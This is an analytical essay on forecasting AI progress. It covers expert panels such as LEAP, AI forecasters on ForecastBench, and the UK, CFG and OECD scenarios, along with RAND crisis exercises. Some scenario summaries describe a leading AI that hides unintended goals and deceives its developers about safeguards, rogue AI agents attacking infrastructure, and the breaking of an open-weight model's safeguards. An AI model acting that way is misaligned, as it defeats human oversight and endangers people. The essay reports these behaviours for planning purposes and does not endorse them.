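| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
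| Product | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Share of the weight | 96% | 4% |

B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, so B's information score is five times as high. But eight of the 20 true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only two should have, so B's calibration score is very low. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score. With a minimum of 0.05, B would get no weight.

The method works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones. For AI, organisers could ask about benchmark scores or time horizons due in a few months. These would be reasonable seeds for a forecast of next year but much weaker ones for the date of HLMI. Answering them well takes a feel for the current trend, whereas a forecast for 2050 depends on whether that trend lasts. Experts also can't improve at long-range questions through practice, because the answers arrive decades later. Neither AI Impacts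 nor the largest standing panel weights experts by their performance on seed questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. At launch it had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the panel's design and first results.

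The panel has two comparison groups, one of members of the public and one of about 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Every month, the participants receive new questions with background data. For most quantities, they estimate a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they write down their reasons. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

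Across the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individuals' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. If variation here means variance, a typical expert's own distribution has a standard deviation 70% (√0.49) of the panel's. A planner who consulted only one expert, however well chosen, would therefore see a range about 30% too narrow to represent the panel, and perhaps centred in the wrong place.

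Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts. This makes it less likely that the results depend on which profession the organisers recruited from, but the groups could still share an error. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected too little progress.

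Background data can also pull experts' answers towards the figures it contains, an effect called anchoring. LEAP asked in what share of US working hours people would use generative AI in 2030, and gave participants a baseline of 2%. The median expert forecast was 18%. The study behind the baseline later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast alone doesn't show whether the experts had a level of 18% in mind or ninefold growth from the baseline. In the first case the forecast still stands, but in the second, using the revised midpoint would raise it to 37%.

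### Wave 8 and the updated timelines

The panel's eighth survey ran in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

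Participants then gave dates assuming that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, and their 50% date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all, but a shift of about seven years is too large to ignore.

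LEAP asks the same people some questions more than once, so it can also measure how their views change. The organisers compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

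The survey's forecasts of METR's time horizons can be compared directly with trend extrapolation. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Extending 1.5 hours to December at the old seven-month doubling time, a rather slow rate, also gives about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

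In their longer-range forecasts, however, the experts expected slower progress than the trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is one and a quarter doublings above 3.4 hours, so the seven-month trend would reach it in autumn 2027. The experts' two answers together imply that the doubling time will rise to more than two years. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but many of them may never have compared the two answers.

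### What judgement adds to a curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP study. In one example, Mayland forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide. He started from a baseline of 0.27% in late 2024 and doubled it every year, which gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

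The numbers come from simple trend extrapolation, and Mayland used judgement to decide whether to trust it. The baseline covered only Waymo, so Mayland checked whether the final count would include other companies and whether they would publish their data. Mayland then ran a pre-mortem, which involves imagining that the forecast was wrong and working out why. An accident might lead to new regulation, or Tesla might convert many existing cars at once. The median expert was more optimistic about 2027, at 7.3%, and Mayland suspects that others gave less weight to how slow it is to expand city by city.

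For the other example, which had no useful trend, Mayland had to estimate when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027. Under the same rule, the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 could not count before late 2028, a delay that a curve fitted to mathematics scores would not have predicted even if it had predicted the proof.

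Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on it was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was being serious or promoting the company. A forecaster can use a single remark like this, which no statistical model of past scores would include, but the forecast can then depend heavily on what the forecaster happens to have read.

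### AI systems as forecasters

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems are far cheaper and quicker, and they now seem to be about as accurate on ordinary questions.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which cover events such as elections. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI models. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.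 The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

A test of equal accuracy found no significant difference for Cassi's system (p = 0.41). There may be no difference, or there may be too few questions to detect one. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters answered once, in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. The organisers adjust the scores for difficulty, but they acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to rush through many questions and could not work in teams.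 Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these are real weaknesses, and the organisers planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more basic problem with the market questions is that most of the AI entries, and all of the superforecasters, could see a recent market price before they answered. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but parity between them on these questions may mean only that both add a little to the same price. The organisers' own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9.

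*AI forecasting in 2026* warns about another common type of evidence, tests on questions that have already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into the system's searches. It also summarises tournaments on Metaculus, which avoid this problem and the outdated human baseline by giving people and bots the same questions about the future. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026.

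The case for near-parity on short-range questions is therefore good even without ForecastBench, but it does not automatically carry over to forecasts about AI. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. AI forecasters also read what human forecasters publish, including their market prices, so agreement between the two on a date for AGI is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

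## Building scenarios

Trend extrapolation and expert elicitation usually produce a range for one quantity at a time, such as a time horizon or the date of AGI. Scenarios describe how several uncertain things might turn out together, including how capable AI systems become, who controls them and how much others rely on them. Most scenario writers don't assign probabilities, so their ranges are plausible ranges, not forecast intervals.

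### From drivers to narratives

Most scenario projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. List the drivers, meaning anything that could substantially change the outcome.
2. Keep the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that are both influential and hard to predict.
3. Give each one a few possible values, often just a low and a high extreme.
4. Combine the values in every possible way.
5. Discard the combinations that make no sense, and choose a few of the rest that differ widely.
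6. Write a narrative for each, explaining how the world got there.
7. Test plans against all of the narratives.

Five drivers with two values each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512. In a method called morphological analysis, planners judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If two values can't occur together, planners discard every combination that contains both. With two-valued drivers, that is a quarter of the total, so one judgement removes 8 of the 32 combinations, even if it is mistaken.

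### The UK scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science followed these steps in 2023 for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* revised the results in June 2026.

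The 2026 version has six critical uncertainties: capability, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation, access and security. Access covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, what their systems cost, and the quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Security covers whether AI systems stay under control and how much harm malicious users can do. The team scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, with 1 and 5 marking extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

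| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs, and organisations give AI little autonomy. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones, which makes AI cheap for both businesses and criminals. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by about 2030. In Take-Off, AI systems that automate AI research outperform experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading system hides goals that its developers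 did not intend.

Scenarios can include breaks in a trend that no fitted curve would predict. The slowdown in Open Frontier, for example, comes from a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of computing power. Scenarios can also show how causes interact. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so a finance ministry couldn't predict which of the two economies to expect from a capability forecast alone, even a perfect one. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, laws and social expectations keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms replace staff, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Lower wages then reduce consumer spending and much of the profit goes abroad, which cancels nearly all the growth that the UK expected from AI.

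An annex describes capability separately, as three trajectories. In Trajectory 1, a slowdown, AI systems by 2030 complete tasks that take an experienced person days, in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as software. In Trajectory 2, continued progress, they complete tasks in those fields that take a person a month or longer. In Trajectory 3, a rapid acceleration, they can pursue goals over any length of time.

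These descriptions already look cautious for checkable tasks. METR's 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, although only at a 50% success rate. The UK Government team cites a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 3,700 hours by the end of 2030, or nearly two working years. "A month or longer" includes two years, but the team seems to have made a large allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and messier work, a difference it mentions as a limitation of the data.

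### What changed from the 2023 set

Four of the five new scenarios have direct predecessors. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, and AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge became Take-Off, which also includes much of the fifth earlier scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI.

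The Augmented Growth scenario is new, and it makes the set less gloomy. In 2023, the Government Office for Science deliberately left out any largely benign future so that every scenario would give policymakers difficult problems to solve. The 2023 set was therefore not evidence that a bad outcome was nearly certain.

Scores from the two sets cannot be compared, because the team defines the ends of each scale relative to the technology of the time. In 2023, a capability score of 1 meant that AI had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s. In the 2026 set, it means that AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The bottom of the UK's plausible range therefore rose a long way in less than three years, which is a reason not to put much trust in the new range. The new range also has no scenario in which progress stalls at the 2026 level, which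 the OECD considers plausible.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its scenarios in a similar way between August 2024 and April 2025. It reduced 25 drivers to nine that it judged relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. It left out job losses because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems became. In 2026, the UK team instead made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs.

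Each of the nine drivers is a statement that is either true or false, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times as fast. CFG discarded the 128 combinations with an escalating race between the US and Chinese governments but no automated AI R&D, because it judged that governments would probably not give AI such priority without it.

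Another rule applies to futures without an international safety agreement. It excludes those in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and the best US developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions are true whenever a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead, so the rule, taken literally, removes every such future in which China has a clear lead. CFG doesn't seem to have intended this. It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It did so because misuse mattered more for policy, not because these futures were unlikely.

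CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control its development. In Plateau, the endings diverge in 2027, when a leading company tries to revive progress by using five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the gains are modest, investment collapses, and society has time to get used to AI that is useful but limited. In the other, the attempt succeeds and a rival releases a comparable open-weight model within months. A research group then breaks the open-weight model's safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. Averaging the two endings would produce a forecast of moderate trouble, which doesn't match either one.

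CFG asked 20 outside experts, none of them working directly for AI companies, to comment on its drafts. It borrowed this idea from Delphi, but its experts were not anonymous to each other because they also debated the drafts together online. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After the experts' comments raised the possibility that countries might settle into a long standoff instead, the team wrote an ending for each outcome. A vote on a shortlist, like the one in the UK in 2023, could not have produced a new ending.

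The projects share some experts. Two of CFG's experts came from the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario also supplied one of the upper limits for CFG's estimates of computing power. Two other contributors later advised the UK team. Similar take-offs in several sets of scenarios are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

### Exercises that play out a scenario

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants respond to a crisis scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, in this case playing senior security advisers to the US president. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. After a briefing, participants discuss what the crisis means and recommend what the president should do. The situation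 then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record which questions the advice depended on and which capabilities and plans the participants wished they had.

The exercise Robot Insurgency begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. If China was responsible, participants would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, participants would want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so participants badly wanted to identify the attacker. In the second round, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They also found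 a few measures that would help in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. In the scenario, US intelligence agencies first report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks the government for support.

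The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the US had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Those most concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China. How people define AGI can therefore change what a government does in a crisis, as well as the date a survey forecasts for AGI.

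These exercises are not experiments, because nobody assigned definitions or deadlines at random, and people who favour aggressive policies may also tend to define AGI as something decisive. Of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, analysts filled 33 and current or former officials only 17. The designers also decided in advance that an AI agent had gone rogue, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely that is.

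RAND's Girven describes the goal of its AGI games as "not prediction but preparedness", and reports 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total number of runs is now in the hundreds. The main product of the games is a list of things to prepare. After a 2026 exercise, for example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) listed better biological surveillance and early warning systems.

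### Testing a policy against several futures

Policymakers can also use written scenarios to test a policy. The UK Government team recommends checking how a draft policy would do in each of the team's five scenarios, and what would have to change for the policy to work there. The team left UK government responses out of the narratives so that officials could add their own.

Suppose a department wants to prevent misuse by agreeing on safeguards with the leading AI companies. In Transformation Economy, two US companies make the leading systems and open-weight models are about 18 months behind, so the agreement would gain some time. In Open Frontier, open-weight models are nearly as good as the leading systems, and users can easily remove their safeguards. In Take-Off, the leading system deceives the companies, so they might keep to the agreement and wrongly believe that it was working. The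 department would learn that it needs a separate plan for open-weight models and an independent way to check the safeguards.

A test like this can miss problems that arise only in futures outside the set. Every UK scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The team acknowledges that adoption could stay low even if AI is very capable, for example because of laws or organisational habits, but none of the five scenarios covers this. A plan to build data centres whenever AI capabilities improve would therefore look safer than it is.

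### Forecasts as a guide to which scenarios matter

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around point estimates. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and its consequences would be severe. By the same reasoning, an agency that expects AGI around 2040 should still have a plan for 2029 if credible forecasters consider that date possible. They also want more conditional forecasts, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a proposed policy would make it more or less likely.

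On this view, funding should go first to things that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. The case for other policies depends on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it is not.

A government can't tell what to prepare for first from a set of scenarios without probabilities. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. The first would prevent £10 billion of damage in Take-Off, and the second would prevent £2 billion in Slow Burn. The first is the better choice only if Take-Off is more than a fifth as likely as Slow Burn. Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present needs, and that a sufficiently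 catastrophic scenario can justify almost any amount of precaution. It is sensible to start with measures that help in every scenario, but those measures also compete with each other for money, and the government still has to decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

Planners who avoid probabilities may still use them without saying so. According to the UK Government, when the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This gave the two slow scenarios no weight in its tests. If a hospital staffing plan relied on very capable AI, the department would not test it against a future in which AI fell short.

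I think the objection is right that some probabilities are necessary, but they can be rough. If Slow Burn has a 30% chance in the example above, the first programme is better as long as Take-Off has more than a 6% chance. An official who can't choose between 10% and 25% for Take-Off can still rank the two programmes. People have known biases when they give probabilities to vivid stories, but these matter less if the decision would be the same across a wide range of probabilities. The UK scenarios would need sharper boundaries before anyone could give them probabilities, because they overlap and the future could begin as one and turn into another.

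## Anchoring scenarios in trends and expert review

Scenario writers can use trends to decide how capable the AI systems in a story should be, and ask experts whether the story makes sense. The scenarios are still the product, and the trends and expert review keep them close to the evidence. In 2019, Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral researcher at Auburn University, published an elaborate plan for working this way. The OECD's report on AI in 2030 follows a much simpler plan, but it did produce a full set of scenarios.

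### A cycle of forecasts, maps and scenarios

Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, objects to forecasts that consist only of dates, and proposes a cycle that also covers the possible routes to transformative AI:

1. Forecasters collect their inputs. The near-essential ones are data mined from patents and research papers, indicators of technical and social change, expert interviews and surveys. Delphi studies, prediction markets, superforecasters and workshops on technical paths are optional.
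2. They show experts a selection of this material and ask how the technologies depend on each other.
3. They distil the answers into a map of future technologies, with a probability distribution for the date of each one.
4. Planners add the political, economic and social factors that the map leaves out. They write three or four broad scenarios and a larger network of detailed ones, and can refine them in a role-playing game.
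5. The forecasters use the map to choose better questions and start again, perhaps once a year.

The map comes from a family of techniques that Gruetzemacher calls scenario mapping. A scenario map is a network in which each point is a scenario or a technology, and each arrow shows that one helps to cause another. The map can hold any number of scenarios. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), traditional methods usually produce two to eight scenarios, while a technique called scenario network mapping produces 30 to 50. Participants in a typical workshop start with several hundred ideas and discard most of them. They can also break any scenario into smaller ones. Fuzzy cognitive maps, an older technique, give every point a value between 0 and 1 and every arrow a weight, so that a computer can work out how a change in one place affects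 the rest.

Gruetzemacher's own addition, judgmental distillation mapping (steps 2 and 3), adds dates to the technologies on the map. Forecasters use ordinary methods for the technologies at the edge of the map, which are close enough to forecast directly. For later technologies, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over draws a date for each nearby technology from its distribution and follows the arrows to get dates for the later ones.

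Suppose experts give reliable memory and long-range planning each a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance that an AI office worker has the capabilities it needs by then is 25% if it needs both and 75% if either is enough. If a single breakthrough would deliver both, the chance is 50% in either case. The forecasts for memory and planning are the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from how the experts think the technologies are connected. Drawing these connections as arrows on a map makes the structural uncertainty visible, because people can dispute a particular arrow, but one map still represents only one view of how AI develops.

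Experts may disagree about how the steps in a scenario connect. In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that they tended to favour routes that matched their own research. The organisers ended up with a loose set of milestones instead of a path. Gruetzemacher and Paradice therefore proposed a modified scenario network workshop, because a network can include several competing routes.

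### How far the framework got

The 2019 paper outlines the framework but does not carry it out, and the distributions in its sample map are random. However, Gruetzemacher did try several parts of the framework. For the survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) collected 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected this to reach 60% within ten years. Respondents at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it, so a map would probably also depend on whom the forecasters invited. The Delphi study *Forecasting AI Progress* then produced questions that forecasting tournaments could use.

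*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), a dissertation with the same main title as the survey, combines these parts. It includes forecasts from two of the techniques, and Gruetzemacher describes it as the first known demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any context. The 2019 paper had suggested checking the method against events one to three years ahead. The dissertation appeared only 13 months later, so it could show that the techniques were usable but not that their forecasts were accurate over three years. Repeating the full cycle every year would be expensive because it needs many AI experts and a team of skilled forecasters.

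### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD team built its scenarios from an analysis of recent trends in AI and the main uncertainties about them. It reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and had a larger expert group review the drafts. It supplemented this work by extrapolating the trends to 2030, to make the scenarios coherent and concrete.

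To describe AI systems consistently, the team used the OECD's nine capability indicators. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The team assumed that scores would not change if progress stalled, so the first row of the table also gives the scores for the best systems of late 2024.

| Scenario | Language | Social interaction | Problem solving | Creativity | Metacognition | Learning and memory | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
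|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Metacognition here means monitoring one's own reasoning and knowing how far to trust it.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, existing methods reach their limits soon after 2025. AI becomes easier to use and spreads further, but the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. In the Progress Slows scenario, systems can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, though people still provide detailed guidance and check important decisions. The OECD compares this to antibiotics, where discoveries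 slowed once researchers had found the easy ones.

In Progress Continues, AI systems carry out professional projects on a computer that would take a person about a month, within limits that people set. Frequent retraining lets the systems learn on the job to some extent. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work and can revise their own strategic goals, although robots still mostly lag behind human workers. The historical parallels are Moore's law and the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than exponentially.

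Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities develop unusually fast or slowly. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, systems become much better at computer work but remain poor at physical tasks.

For each scenario, the OECD lists evidence for and against. The evidence for continued progress includes estimates that developers could keep increasing training compute at the current rate until 2030, when a single training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did. Such a run might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. The evidence for a slowdown includes the limited room to scale up reinforcement learning further, since the compute used for it was growing tenfold a year.

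### The growth rules

The OECD also gave each scenario a simple rule for the growth of time horizons. The 50% horizons below are its published figures for software tasks. The 80% horizons come from applying the same rules to GPT-5's starting point of 26 minutes, assuming eight doublings of seven months each, as the published 24-day figure implies.

| Scenario | Growth rule | 50% horizon, mid-2030 | 80% horizon, mid-2030 |
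|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 11 hours |
| Progress Continues | One doubling every seven months | 24 days | About 110 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month |

The days and months in these figures are easy to misread because the OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, while time horizons measure working time. Its 24 days are therefore about 585 hours of work, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. The text also mistakenly gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, apparently from misreading 2 hours and 17 minutes. The table behind the extrapolations has the correct figure, 137 minutes.

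The team did the same for six other kinds of task, with much less data. In the Progress Continues scenario, the horizon for navigating websites grows from 2.5 minutes to 14 days, while the horizon for driving without human help reaches only one day.

The rules are illustrations, and the OECD calls the 10% figure for acceleration "relatively arbitrary". It calculates that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration, so this one assumption can shift the date by ten years. The experts did not narrow that range, because the team asked them what they expected AI to be able to do, not how fast horizons would grow.

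### Why all four stayed in

The OECD assigns no probabilities to its scenarios because it considers the uncertainty too great. Researchers did not know whether larger models would keep bringing useful gains, whether reasoning training in mathematics and coding would carry over to other work, or whether AI would speed up its own development. The interviewed experts had little confidence in their own forecasts and often disagreed. The OECD therefore concludes that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the scenarios.

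But the OECD's own material suggests that some scenarios are less likely than others. When asked what performance to expect in 2030, the experts described levels that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, and only some of them considered a halt plausible. In its case against Progress Stalls, the team writes that new algorithms are likely to improve AI before 2030 and that larger models are likely to bring at least small gains. Together, these claims imply that a complete stall is unlikely.

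Asking experts whether a scenario is plausible is also a weak test. Suppose one yes is enough to keep a scenario, and each of nine independent experts has a 20% chance of saying yes. The scenario then has an 87% chance of being kept (1 − 0.8⁹), and adding experts raises that chance. Asking for probabilities would at least have distinguished scenarios that most experts expected from those that a few could not rule out.

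### What the range excludes

The four scenarios exclude very little as a range for 2030. They run from roughly the AI of 2025 to human-level ability in all seven non-physical indicators, and one variant extends the top to superintelligence. AI could hardly end up above this range, though it could end up below it if, for example, a war cut off the computing power needed to run existing systems. The main scenarios exclude robots that fully match people, but two variants include them.

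An expert who gave ranges as wide as "somewhere between unchanged and superhuman" would be right almost every time but score almost nothing for information in Cooke's classical model. A planner choosing between two AI budgets for 2030 would learn little from such a forecast.

The scenario descriptions within the range are more useful. A ministry that wants officials to approve every important decision by an AI agent could see that this fits the Progress Slows scenario, where people already review such decisions. In Progress Continues, agents complete much larger projects with little supervision, and much faster than people could, so the ministry would need limits that work without constant approval. The range can also correct overconfidence, because anyone certain that AI has peaked, or that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, has to address the evidence against that view.

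The growth rules exclude far more than the endpoints do, because they imply a particular horizon at every date along the way.

### The first year of data

The next table starts each rule from GPT-5's release in August 2025 and compares the results with two of METR's later measurements.

| | 80% horizon, May 2026 | 50% horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | At most 52 minutes | At most 4.6 hours |
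| Progress Slows | 61 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | 10.1 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 65 minutes | 11.2 hours |
| Measured by METR | 186 minutes | 27 hours |

Both measurements are far above all four paths. Even under Progress Accelerates, the 50% horizon would not reach 27 hours until around June 2027. METR changed its tasks after measuring GPT-5, so part of the gap may come from the new tasks. They would have to exaggerate the horizon by a factor of 2.4 to account for the gap between the November result and the accelerated path, and by a factor of six for the stalled path. A factor of 2.4 is possible, since a reanalysis of METR's data found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by about that much.

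All four paths begin with a seven-month doubling, and after nine months the three that keep growing are only four minutes apart. Although the scenarios range from a plateau to superhuman AI in 2030, they therefore covered a very narrow range for 2026, and the measurement fell outside it. A faster starting rate was available at the time. Soon after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025. At that rate, GPT-5's 137-minute horizon would have grown to about 24 hours by November 2026, close to the measured 27 hours.

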